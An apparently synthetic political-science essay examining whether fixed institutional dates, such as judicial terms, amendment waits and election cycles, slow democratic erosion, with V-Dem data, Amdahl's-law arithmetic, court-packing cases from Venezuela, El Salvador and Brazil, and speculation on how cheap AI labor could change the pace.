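# Fixed institutional calendars as a speed limit on democratic erosion

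## Democratic erosion and its usual pace

Democratic erosion is the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, the legislature, the media and civil liberties by an elected government. Political scientists also call it backsliding. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, quote Nancy Bermeo's common definition, the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of institutions that sustain a democracy. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, add that the damage must be deliberate and done by people who came to power through elections.

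The most common form of democratic erosion is what Bermeo named executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the executive one after another. Leaders usually target the courts and the legislature's oversight powers, but they may also target ombudsmen, anti-corruption agencies and central banks. Haggard and Kaufman describe a typical sequence. A leader wins office in a polarized country and gains control of the legislature, which they say appears necessary because only a compliant legislature will rewrite the laws on judges, media and elections. The leader then tests the limits one initiative at a time, and each success makes the next one easier.

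Erosion may or may not end in a final seizure of power, after which no legal means of removing the ruler remains. Until then the government can still lose power, as Poland's Law and Justice party did after the 2023 election, although it had been weakening Polish institutions since 2015.

In a military coup, soldiers take power by force or the threat of it. In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), the sitting head of government abruptly throws off the constitutional limits on the office. Haggard and Kaufman leave both out of their study because they want to explain threats that arise within the constitutional process. A coup sets aside the legal order and all its dates at once, whereas a government that erodes democracy through laws and appointments has to deal with any terms and deadlines the law contains, or find a way around them.

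### How researchers date a decline

Most figures on the speed of erosion come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and covers 202 countries and territories, in some cases back to 1789.

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts: suffrage, whether officials are elected, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The first two are largely matters of record, while the other three depend on experts' answers to specific questions, such as how much the government harasses journalists. The Liberal Democracy Index combines this score with measures of how far courts and the legislature constrain the executive and how well the law protects individual liberties.

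V-Dem researchers built a dataset called Episodes of Regime Transformation, which uses yearly scores to identify when declines begin and end. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, sets out its rules. A possible decline, or autocratization episode, starts in the first year the electoral index falls by at least 0.01, but it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. A country that goes from 0.80 to 0.78, then 0.74, then 0.69 therefore enters the dataset in the third year of its decline, and the researchers date the start back to the first. The episode stays open until the score rises by at least 0.03 in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without a change. The researchers then date its end to the last year with a fall of at least 0.01.

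Dating the start of a decline as well as the collapse shows how long the decline lasted. In Turkey, the Justice and Development Party won its majority in 2002. Maerz and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2007, seven years before the democratic breakdown of 2014, when the country no longer met the minimum standard for a democracy. Of the 84 completed declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 65 ended in breakdown.

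Some of the slowness in the data comes from scoring rules tied to the electoral calendar. V-Dem's experts reassess the indicators on elections only in election years, so a government that captures the election commission the year after a vote may keep its old score on those items for some time. The rules for recording a breakdown can cause a similar delay. Once a country has dropped below the democratic minimum, Maerz and colleagues record a breakdown when it abolishes multiparty elections, holds an election that is not free and fair, or goes five years without recovering. If a leader keeps holding elections, the breakdown is therefore usually not recorded until the next one.

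### How long declines take

Nord and colleagues report that countries in the current wave of autocratization, which they trace back at least 25 years, have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States did between 2023 and 2025. The United States fell 0.22 points on the liberal index, mostly in 2025. The decade is a rule of thumb, and their examples vary widely. A fall of that size took a little over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and roughly ten under both Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

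A country's democracy score rarely falls far in a single year. Since 2000 there have been only six larger one-year drops than the American one in 2025, in five countries. Five of them came with military coups, in Fiji in 2000, Thailand in 2006 and 2014, Myanmar in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022. The sixth was in Tunisia in 2022, the year after President Kais Saïed's self-coup. The whole dataset, which goes back to 1789, has 35 larger one-year drops, or 0.14 percent of the total.

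Recent declines have also been shallower, as Lührmann and Lindberg noted in *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines*, a debate published by Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues (2019). Elected incumbents were responsible for more than two-thirds of the episodes that began after 1994, and the median total fall was less than half that of earlier episodes. Recent rulers have tended to weaken elections and parliaments rather than abolish them outright, as earlier rulers often did.

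Fast declines in democracy still happen. In *Disruption or Erosion?*, Kevin Walz, a political scientist at the University of Mainz, took 94 declines in democracies since 1900 and tested every cut-off from one year to ten for separating fast declines from slow ones. Yearly rates of decline varied widely within both groups at every cut-off, but they varied least when the line was set at five years. By that measure, 69 of the declines were fast and 25 were slow, and more than half of the fast ones that ended in a change of regime have happened since 1989. Walz concludes that slow declines now occur alongside fast ones but have not replaced them.

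These numbers measure something different from "about a decade", though they seem to conflict with it. Walz measures how long each episode lasted, regardless of how far democracy declined, and the 94 include military coups. Coups and gradual erosion can also occur in the same episode. Maerz and colleagues found at least one coup in more than a third of the postwar declines that ended in breakdown, typically late in the process. A decade fairly describes how long prominent elected leaders have taken to do deep damage, but it is too long to describe democratic decline in general.

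Walz also suggests that the line falls at five years because that is roughly one election period. Elections are citizens' best chance to remove a government. A leader who means to stay can change the rules fast enough that the next vote is no longer a threat, or go slowly to avoid giving voters a clear reason to mobilize. This is an interpretation, and the statistical pattern behind it is loose, but it is an early hint that election dates may shape the pace of erosion.

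### The dispute over expert coding

The main doubt about all such figures is that they depend on experts' judgment. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* looked for the global decline in indicators that require little judgment and mostly did not find it. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend over time. One indicator, the number of journalists jailed by governments, did get worse, although killings of journalists fell.

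Little and Meng suspect that V-Dem's experts have become stricter. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is harsher than colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over the years. If a decade of news about dying democracies made all the experts stricter, as it could have, the model would show a decline that had not happened. Little and Meng's claim is about the global average, and they accept that democracy has eroded in Hungary and Venezuela.

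V-Dem's researchers replied that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores would have fallen everywhere, and they have not. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues count 32 countries with a clear fall on the electoral index between 2012 and 2022, 11 with a clear rise and more than 100 with no significant change. They also checked whether experts had gone back and lowered their own earlier scores, as people growing more pessimistic might. Fewer than 1.4 percent had changed anything, and the changes did not lean toward pessimism. Knutsen and colleagues also argue that the objective indicators set a low bar, since a leader who bullies broadcasters but does not tamper with ballot boxes can pass most of them.

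In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng pointed out that none of the tests so far had directly examined a shift in standards over time. They also asked why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have successfully weakened the protections of democracy, a question that remains difficult for those who argue that they have.

A later experiment came closer to a direct test. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), their average rating was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.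 The same question did, however, make experts more pessimistic about restaurants in their country. The main result is somewhat reassuring, but a single survey question is a weak prompt for people who are mostly pessimistic already, and it cannot reproduce the effect of ten years of headlines.

Other evidence is mixed. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for the suspected bias in 19 waves of surveys on American democracy and found no sign of it, though they also say that they did not test for it directly. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* scores countries on observable indicators and finds that the global average is flat or has declined modestly at most. Replacing the experts with software does not settle the matter either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that when two language models coded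 V-Dem's indicators, the models' political leanings strongly affected their scores.

The dispute affects the study of speed, though less than it affects counts of how many countries are in decline. If experts' standards tightened gradually, every country's score would drift slightly downward, and real declines would look longer and smoother than they were. The dates on which a parliament passed a law or a judge left office do not depend on those standards, so they are better evidence than the index about timing in any single country.

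### Three explanations of slowness

Three things could account for the years that elected leaders have usually needed: fixed dates, labor and caution.

Fixed dates are the terms, intervals, waiting periods and deadlines set by law. Together they make up a country's institutional calendar. A judge with a nine-year term may have six years left when a new government arrives. A party that lacks the votes to amend the constitution may be unable to get them before the next election. On this explanation, erosion is slow because leaders who are ready to act have to wait for these dates.

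Labor here means drafting the statutes, finding loyal people who can run a ministry or a court, and keeping track of critics. Tsveta Petrova, a specialist on Central and Eastern Europe, makes a comparison that fits this explanation in the debate that Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues published. She writes that Poland's Law and Justice party carried out reforms in its first two years in office that had taken Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, nearly six. She suggests that Fidesz was still inventing the method, whereas the Polish government could copy it. If she is right, Fidesz spent some of those six years working out what to do.

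A cautious leader chooses to go slowly. Lührmann and Lindberg argue that sudden moves have become riskier because they reduce a ruler's legitimacy and can provoke protest at home or intervention from abroad. When President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia refused to accept defeat in the 2016 election, neighboring countries sent troops and Jammeh went into exile. Petrova's comparison supports this explanation as well, since she finds that the faster Polish changes met stronger resistance than the slower Hungarian ones.

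If artificial intelligence makes labor cheap, its effect on the pace of democratic erosion will depend on why erosion has been slow. Where labor was the obstacle, a government with capable AI systems could do in months what used to take years. Where the obstacle was a date, the government would still have to wait as long as before, unless AI helped it find a way around the date. Where leaders held back out of caution, the effect would depend on whether AI changed what they feared, for instance by making protests easier to predict or officials easier to replace.

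The three can also overlap, which makes it hard to say how much of a decade each one accounts for. Suppose a government has to wait three years for a seat on the constitutional court to open, and spends one of those years writing a media law that it wants the new court to uphold. Software that drafts the law in a week would not save any time, because the seat would still open on the same day.

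## How a fixed date can slow a government, and how to tell whether it did

A court seat that falls vacant in three years delays a government only if the government would have filled it sooner. If the government has no candidate yet, or does not dare to appoint one, the date causes no delay. A binding date is a fixed date that delays a step the government was otherwise ready and able to take. This definition is hard to apply because, although anyone can look up a date in a statute, a government's readiness usually has to be inferred from what it did.

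### Four kinds of timing rule

Fixed terms set how long a person or body holds office, such as four years for a parliament or nine for a constitutional judge. Many courts and commissions have staggered terms, which end in different years, so that no election or government fills all the seats at once.

Minimum waits require time to pass before a decision. In *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Richard Albert calls them deliberation floors when they apply to a pending constitutional amendment. He gives the example of Italy, where each house must debate an amendment twice, at least three months apart. In South Korea, the president must put a proposed amendment before the public for at least twenty days. Some constitutions go further and forbid amendment for a period, which Albert calls a safe harbour. Greece allows no revision within five years of the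 last one, and in Estonia nobody may reintroduce a rejected amendment on the same issue for a year.

Under a third arrangement, one parliament proposes a change and a newly elected one must confirm it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden all amend their constitutions this way. The length of the delay depends on who controls the election date. In Belgium, Iceland, Luxembourg, Montenegro and the Netherlands, the amendment procedure itself dissolves parliament, according to the *Report on Choosing the Date of an Election* by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. A government there may not have to wait out the rest of a term, but it does have to risk its seats in an election.

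A deadline, unlike a waiting period, sets the latest date for a decision. Australia uses both, requiring a referendum on a constitutional amendment between two and six months after parliament passes it. The United States Constitution sets neither for ratifying amendments, so the states could ratify the Twenty-Seventh Amendment in 1992, more than two hundred years after Congress proposed it.

A deadline can make a government act faster, sometimes lowering the quality of its work. *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a study of American agencies, warns that agencies working to a deadline may skip public consultation. A deadline can also give opponents a reason to delay, since a proposal that misses it may die. In Colombia, opponents of President Álvaro Uribe used parliamentary procedure to slow his initiatives. Rogers and Bisarya recount in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding* that these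 opponents won concessions once the majority realized it was running out of time. By their account, public support for one referendum fell from 81 to 46 percent in the meantime, so the delay reduced support for the measures as well as postponing them.

### Why legislatures and constitutions have them

Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that timing rules are found throughout public law and serve two main purposes. One is to reduce agency problems, which arise when people who act for others pursue their own interests. Party leaders act for ordinary legislators, and legislators act for the public. A mandatory wait between readings of a bill gives ordinary members time to find out what their leaders have put in it, and a delay until after an election gives voters the same chance. The other is to prevent poor deliberation, such as a panicked vote after an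 attack or a scandal.

A waiting period may fail against a leader who means to dismantle democracy. A cooling-off period works on people who might change their minds. If the governing party is disciplined and has planned the change for years, its members will vote the same way three months later. The wait then helps only if people outside the party use it, for example to organize protests or go to court.

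In *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), the political scientist Juan Linz described democracy as government *pro tempore*, meaning that those who govern do so for a limited time, after which voters can replace them. The limit makes defeat easier to accept, since the losers will get another chance. It also puts pressure on the winners to carry out their plans before their time runs out. Recent evidence suggests that the limit still constrains leaders even where democracy is eroding. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) count 27 cases of erosion since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarianism, mostly after losing an election or reaching a term limit.

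Timing rules can also make a change easier to pass. *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* (Fagan 2016) discusses "sunrise" rules, which delay when a law takes effect. Legislators who would refuse a reform that starts today may accept one that starts in several years. Fagan has useful reforms in mind, but a government could use the same device to get a harmful change past reluctant allies.

### Blocked steps and open intervals

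A fixed date directly limits how fast a government can move only if it blocks a step. A judicial vacancy date does this, because the government cannot fill the seat until the judge leaves. The four years between two elections fix when voters next get a say, but they do not limit how many laws a government passes or how many officials it replaces in the meantime.

Rogers and Bisarya call backsliding "gradual but rapid". Each measure is small, so the process looks slow next to a coup, but governments often pass many measures within a single term. In the first hundred days of Robert Fico's government in Slovakia, which took office in 2023, more than 72 percent of bills went through under fast-track procedures, including one that abolished the Office of the Special Prosecutor. In one term, between 2015 and 2019, Poland's Law and Justice party brought the courts, the prosecution service, the civil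 service and much of the media under political control with a simple majority and no constitutional amendment.

Even a wait that blocks one step may do little to slow a whole program. The Polish Senate cannot veto a bill, but it has thirty days to debate one before sending it back to the lower house. After the opposition won the Senate in 2019, it used those days to obtain opinions from the Venice Commission and mobilize the public. But these waits run at the same time, so if the lower house sends over twenty bills on the same day, all twenty can be back within thirty days. A wait slows a program much more when each step depends on the one before, as when a government needs a friendly court in place before it dares to pass an election law.

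If labor becomes cheaper, a government may take more steps before the next election rather than reach it sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper about work done with AI agents, draws a similar contrast between finishing a fixed task sooner and getting through more routine tasks in the same time. A government that could have rewritten ten institutional laws in a term might rewrite thirty. The opposition would face the voters on the same day, but under many more rules written by its opponent.

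### The bottleneck formula

For a program whose steps do have to follow one another, a formula from computing gives a first idea of how much faster labor would help. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, describes what happens to a whole process when only one part of it speeds up. Let p be the share of the total time that labor accounts for, and suppose labor becomes s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes

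1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The term 1 − p is the time that labor has nothing to do with, and p/s is what remains of the labor. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero, and the gain approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a project in which engineers spend a fifth of their time producing candidate designs. If a tool makes that stage twenty times faster, the whole project becomes only about 1.23 times faster. A tool that produced designs instantly would make it only 1.25 times faster.

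The example below is a democratic erosion that lasts ten years. Its values of p are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for any country.

| Share of the ten years due to labor (p) | Duration if labor is 10 times faster | Duration if labor takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.8 years | 2 years |

Most of the variation comes from p. With p at 0.2, making labor instantaneous rather than ten times faster saves about ten more weeks over a decade. To estimate how much AI could shorten erosion, it is therefore more useful to find out what took up the years than to forecast precisely how capable the software will be, at least once it is several times faster than people at the relevant work.

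*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version of this reasoning, in which each part of a process has its own share of the original time and its own speedup. Suppose labor takes four of the ten years, waiting for dates takes four and caution takes two. If labor becomes ten times faster and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6.4 years. If the leader also becomes bolder and halves the time spent on caution, it falls to 5.4. But faster moves might instead provoke more resistance and make the leader spend four years on caution instead of two. The total would then be 8.4 years, and most of the time saved on labor would be lost.

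### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the parts come one after another, but *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that the duration of a real project depends on its critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest. Faster work saves no time if its output would have been ready before a mandatory review anyway.

In the earlier example, a government spends one year of a three-year wait for a court seat drafting its media law. Drafting ten times faster would still leave the total at three years, but someone who counted the drafting as a third of the total would get 2.1 years from the formula. If the drafting took four years, speeding it up would save at most one year, because the government would still have to wait three years for the seat.

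The calculation shifts in the opposite direction if a government uses a bypass, meaning any way of taking a step before its date, whether by changing the rule, reinterpreting it, using an exception or breaking it. In the first row of the table, eight of the ten years are spent waiting. A government that bypassed every wait would finish in two years without AI, and in about ten weeks if its labor were also ten times faster. So AI could matter a good deal if it helped a government find or carry out a bypass, even where labor accounts for little of the elapsed time.

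Fixed dates can also turn a small saving in labor into a large saving in time, which the formula doesn't capture. Suppose a country has four-year terms and two successive parliaments must approve an amendment. If the government finishes its draft a month before the election, the outgoing parliament can pass it and the next one can confirm it soon afterwards. If the draft is ready a month after the election, the second vote has to wait until after the next election, about four years later. Finishing the draft two months sooner would therefore bring the amendment forward by about four years, provided the government won the election in between.

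### What binding dates would leave in the record

Development economists face a similar problem when they try to identify which obstacle is holding back a country's growth. Ricardo Hausmann, who developed a method called growth diagnostics with Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, compares it to medical diagnosis. In a passage quoted in the post *What do people make of growth diagnostics*, he says each combination of obstacles should produce its own symptoms. The three possible causes of slow erosion should also leave different evidence.

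If fixed dates hold a government back, its important steps should cluster just after vacancies and elections. The gap between the date and the step is especially informative. A government that has been waiting for a seat will have a candidate ready and fill the seat within days or weeks. If the seat stays empty for eight months although nothing prevents an appointment, the vacancy date was not holding the government back. Draft bills and lists of nominees from before the date are even better evidence because they show directly that the government was ready.

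Clustering after elections is harder to interpret than clustering after vacancies. New governments tend to act early, while they are popular and their opponents are disorganized, so a burst of laws in the first year also fits the caution explanation. A mid-term burst that follows a judge's retirement has fewer rival explanations. The dates should also come from legal records rather than V-Dem's index, which rescores elections on a schedule that could make declines cluster around them regardless of what the government did.

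Other things being equal, democracy should erode more slowly in countries that stagger terms over a longer period. But countries seldom differ in this alone, since one that gives its judges long, staggered terms may also have stronger courts and a more watchful public. Comparing institutions within one country avoids some of this problem. Suppose a government takes over the broadcasting council in its first year, when the members' terms end, but the constitutional court only in its sixth, when a majority of seats is vacant. The government's general caution and competence are much the same throughout, so the difference in dates becomes a more plausible cause of the delay. However, the government may still have left the court until later because it was the riskier target.

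If fixed dates slow governments, those that can change the dates should move faster than those that cannot. This is the most direct of the three tests, but it is confounded because a majority large enough to rewrite the calendar also means a weak opposition, which gives the government less reason for caution. The one available comparison also goes against the prediction. Fidesz had the votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution and Law and Justice lacked them in Poland, yet Tsveta Petrova found that the Polish government carried out comparable reforms in much less time.

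Attempts to bypass a fixed date are also evidence that it was a constraint, because a government that uses votes and goodwill to remove a date probably wanted to act sooner than the date allowed. Governments may have removed the dates they most wanted to escape, so a record of how long they waited may leave out some of the strongest constraints. A date may still have obstructed a government that did not wait long.

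If labor is what slows a government, the biggest jobs should take longest, and a government that can copy a neighbor's laws should move faster than one that has to invent them. If caution is the obstacle, delays should be longer when the threat of opposition is greater. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, similarly argues that American agencies finish some rules faster than others partly for strategic reasons, because the president, Congress and the courts can all overturn their work. Faster drafting would not help a ministry that is holding a finished draft until a hostile committee chair retires.

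### Dates that a vote can move

Many fixed dates are easier to change than they look. If an ordinary statute sets a judge's term at nine years, a parliamentary majority may be able to shorten it quickly, unless a court stops it. A government that wants the seat but lacks a majority has to wait for the vacancy or for an election that gives it the votes. Two governments facing the same nine-year term can therefore wait for very different lengths of time because one has a majority and the other doesn't.

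Constitutional dates often only raise the number of votes required. Portugal and Cape Verde both have a safe harbour, but Albert notes that an extraordinary supermajority of the legislature can override either one. A party with that many votes faces no delay. Rogers and Bisarya make the same point about supermajority requirements in general, which were little help in Hungary because Fidesz had a supermajority.

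A government can sometimes change a fixed date with fewer votes than it seems to need. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes an Israeli provision that only a two-thirds majority can change directly. But a simple majority can change the clause that imposes the two-thirds requirement, and then change the provision. The same method would work on any date whose protecting clause is easier to amend than the date itself.

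A rule that constitutional amendments must pass a second vote after an election is harder to abolish if it also covers changes to the amendment procedure. A majority that wants to abolish the second vote must then go through an election to do it. An article in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Summer 2017 Bulletin* lists a compulsory second vote after an election alongside larger majorities and additional veto players (people or bodies whose agreement the law requires) as ways of making a constitution harder to change. The government has to win again as well as wait. If it loses, the amendment may never pass, so the number of years until the election understates the effect the rule can have.

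Scholars disagree about whether the written rules matter much. In *Changing the Rules*, Tsebelis (2025) reports that Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined 790 past and present constitutions and found no statistically significant link between the amendment procedure and how often countries amended. They and others put more weight on political culture. Tsebelis argues that the rules do matter if one properly measures how many actors must agree and by what majorities. This dispute is about how often constitutions change, so it offers little direct evidence of how quickly a determined government can change one, but it is still a reason to be careful about calculating a delay from the text alone. A five-year ban on amendments, for example, would make a government wait five years if it lacked the votes to lift the ban, but might not delay a government that had them.

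## Judges' terms: waiting for vacancies, and ways of not waiting

Governments that erode democracy usually go after the courts early. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, examined 69 declines that began in democracies and found that checks by other state institutions, including courts, tend to weaken first and elections last. An independent high court can hold up much of what comes later. Gamboa, García-Holgado and González-Ocantos (2024), in *Courts against backsliding*, describe courts in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico that blocked or watered down measures to strengthen the executive. (Mexico has since replaced nearly all its judges through popular elections, as *Mexico's Judicial Elections* (2026) reports.)

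A new government often inherits judges whom its opponents chose. Kosař and Šipulová (2023) point out in *Comparative court-packing* that the government can wait for ordinary vacancies, which may not occur during its time in office, or refuse to wait. Governments that refuse usually pack the court, which means changing who controls it by adding seats, removing judges or forcing early retirement.

### How long waiting takes

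Suppose a court has N seats, and its judges serve single, evenly staggered terms of T years. One seat then opens every T/N years, and a government that starts with no allies on the court needs just over half the seats for a majority.

| Seats (N) | Term in years (T) | Years between vacancies | Longest wait for a majority | Seats filled in four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 9 | 0.6 | 4.8 years (8 seats) | 6 or 7 |
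| 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 years (5 seats) | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 2 | 10 years (5 seats) | 2 |

The waits in the table are for a government that takes office just after a seat has been filled. If a seat is about to open instead, the wait is almost one interval shorter, so the ten years in the last row could be just over eight.

How long a government must wait to appoint a majority of a court depends far more on the length of the judges' terms than on the number of seats. If terms are evenly staggered and the number of seats is odd, the longest wait is T/2 + T/(2N), where T is the length of the term and N is the number of seats. That is slightly more than half a term. In Latin America, the average fixed term for high-court judges rose from five years in 1925 to eight in 2015, according to *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America* (Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán, 2026). With an eight-year term, the longest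 wait would be a little over four years, about as long as many presidents serve before they face re-election.

Allies already on the court shorten the wait only if they stay long enough. Suppose 3 of the 15 judges in the first row favor the government. If their terms end last, the government needs five vacancies and has its majority within three years. If their terms end first, its first three appointments replace its own supporters, and it still needs 4.8 years. If terms are not staggered, the wait can range from nothing to a full term. Until 2001, Honduran justices served four-year terms concurrent with the president's, so a new president did not have to wait.

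Justices of the US Supreme Court serve for life, so a president can't predict how long the wait for a vacancy will be. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in his four years as president, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first four. Reformers have proposed staggered eighteen-year terms, with two appointments in every presidential term. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated five such plans, testing each with every adoption year from 1937 to 1970. They used the actual presidents and Senates, and assumed that justices would die at the same rate as other federal judges of their age.

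The plans differed most in how long they would take to have full effect. The fastest begins replacing sitting justices immediately and would have all nine seats on eighteen-year terms within 16 years. The average is 10.6 years, because some sitting justices would die before their turn to be replaced. The slowest lets sitting justices stay for life and would take 52.4 years on average.

In simulations, all five plans made lopsided courts rarer. Presidents of a single party had appointed at least three-quarters of the justices in 59.5 percent of the years from 1937 to 2020, compared with a simulated median of 27.5 to 41.2 percent, depending on the plan. But under the fastest plan the majority also changed hands more often, 1.6 times every twenty years compared with 0.9 in reality. Regular vacancies prevent a president from getting three seats at once by chance, but a party that keeps winning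 elections can still dominate the court.

The simulations also take election results as given. A ten-year wait is a strong protection if voters have two or three fair chances to remove the government in that time, but a government that has already tilted the elections can expect to still be in office when the fifth seat opens.

### Brazil: two vacancies in four years

Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022, spent much of his term in conflict with the country's highest court, the Supreme Federal Tribunal. Its eleven justices serve until they turn 75, and only two reached that age while he was in office, fewer than usual. *Los legados de la inestabilidad judicial en América Latina* (Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola 2017) puts the chance that a Brazilian justice would leave in a typical year between 1900 and 2010 at 9 percent, or about four vacancies in four years on an eleven-member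 court.

The first retirement date clearly determined when Bolsonaro could fill a seat on the court. He nominated Kassio Nunes Marques before Celso de Mello left in October 2020, and the Senate confirmed the nominee within about ten days of the departure. The calendar explains only part of the delay in filling the second seat. Bolsonaro nominated André Mendonça in July 2021, as soon as Marco Aurélio Mello retired, but the chairman of a Senate committee put off the hearing for more than four months.

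Bolsonaro's side also tried to change when judges would retire. Kosař and Šipulová mention a 2019 proposal to lower the judges' retirement age back to 70, where it had been until 2015. Four of the eleven justices were already older than that, but four appointments would still have left Bolsonaro two short of a majority. The change also required a constitutional amendment, which needs three-fifths of each house in two rounds of voting, and he did not have the votes.

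Jair Bolsonaro left office with two appointees on Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. In September 2025 a five-judge panel of the court, which included neither appointee, convicted him of plotting a coup.

### Adding seats

A government with enough votes in the legislature can enlarge the court and fill the new seats itself. If h of the N judges are hostile, the other N − h are friendly. Adding a loyal judges gives the government N − h + a votes, which must exceed h. It therefore needs

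a > 2h − N

new seats. On a nine-member court with five hostile judges, 2h − N is 1, so two new seats are enough. If all nine are hostile, it takes ten, and the court has to more than double.

Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan would have given him six new seats on the nine-member US Supreme Court, enough to outvote as many as seven opponents. Congress did not pass it, but by the end of 1941 deaths and retirements had allowed him to name seven of the nine justices. In Argentina, Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five seats to nine in 1990. One of the five sitting judges, Jorge Bacqué, resigned in protest, which gave Menem five seats to fill instead of four, and so a majority even if the remaining four judges opposed him.

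In 2004, Venezuela's governing coalition added twelve seats to the Supreme Court, many more than it needed for a bare majority. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Courts*, lawyers there believed that the court's 20 members were evenly divided between supporters and opponents of President Hugo Chávez. With h = 10 and N = 20, 2h − N is zero, so one new seat would have tipped the balance.

One reason may be that the court decides cases in six chambers, and the law added two seats to each. The electoral chamber was handling a dispute over a referendum to remove Chávez from office, and two of its three judges sided with the opposition. 2h − N is 1 for that chamber, so the government needed exactly the two seats that the law provided. The government's supporters said the expansion would relieve overworked judges, but Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault* noted that the electoral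 chamber had the fewest cases.

In December 2004 the coalition filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies among the old ones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela Chavez Allies Pack Supreme Court* (2004). Those 17 judges made up a bare majority of the 32-member court, so the coalition would have controlled it even if the other 15 had all been opponents.

Waiting for vacancies would have taken years longer. The constitution gives justices a single twelve-year term, and a constituent assembly had chosen all twenty of the original justices in March 2000, so apart from deaths and resignations, their seats would not have opened until 2012.

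The coalition lacked the votes to avoid this wait lawfully. The constitution requires a two-thirds majority to change laws on the structure of state institutions or to remove a justice. The coalition passed its law by a simple majority anyway, and the law allowed the National Assembly to annul a justice's appointment by a simple majority too. In June 2004 the Assembly annulled the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written a ruling in favor of officers accused of taking part in a coup. It had voted to remove him in 2002, but the Supreme Court had blocked the decision. In July two judges of the electoral chamber retired while facing indefinite suspension.

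These three departures came within about two months of the law, while the twelve new seats stayed empty for seven months. Chávez won the referendum in August. No fixed date prevented the coalition from filling the seats earlier, so the remaining delay came from the work of choosing judges, from political calculation or from both.

### Removing judges and retiring them early

If a government removes hostile judges and leaves their seats empty, it again needs more than 2h − N removals. If it replaces them, it needs only half as many, because each replacement removes a hostile vote and adds a friendly one. On a 15-seat court with 12 hostile judges, the government needs ten new seats, ten removals without replacement, or five replacements. Even so, Kosař and Šipulová found that expansion is the most common method, perhaps because it seems easier to reconcile with the rule of law.

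Lowering the retirement age replaces many judges at once without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. Bangladesh lowered it from 65 to 62 in 1977, with immediate effect, and several justices lost their posts. Hungary and Poland did much the same in the 2010s. How quickly such a law changes a court depends on whether it covers sitting judges. When Britain introduced a retirement age of 75 in 1959, it applied the rule only to new judges, and the last judge with life tenure, Lord Denning, stayed until 1982.

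Politicians who cannot fill a seat themselves may be able to keep it empty. Czech President Václav Klaus refused to nominate candidates for the Constitutional Court, which severely restricted its work between 2003 and 2005. In the United States, the Senate declined to consider Barack Obama's nominee Merrick Garland in 2016. The senators chose to wait for an election that might give them a nominee they preferred, and the next president filled the seat.

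El Salvador shows how several of these methods can work together. Its Supreme Court has 15 judges with nine-year terms, as in the first row of the table, but the Legislative Assembly elects them in groups of five every three years. A party that wins control of the Assembly just before one of these elections can fill ten seats in three years, while a party that wins control just afterwards needs six years.

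President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in February 2021. When the new Assembly first met, on 1 May, it dismissed the attorney general and all the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that reviews laws. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, recounts that the Assembly appointed successors the same day, without giving the dismissed judges a hearing or following the constitution's selection procedure. Most of the dismissed judges had terms running until 2027. At the end of June the Assembly elected five more judges at the regular renewal, so within two months it had chosen ten of the Supreme Court's fifteen judges.

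The government had to wait for the new legislature to take office. Bukele had been in open conflict with the chamber since 2020, when it ruled against some of his pandemic measures, but his opponents controlled the Assembly until May 2021. His party acted within hours of gaining the votes it needed.

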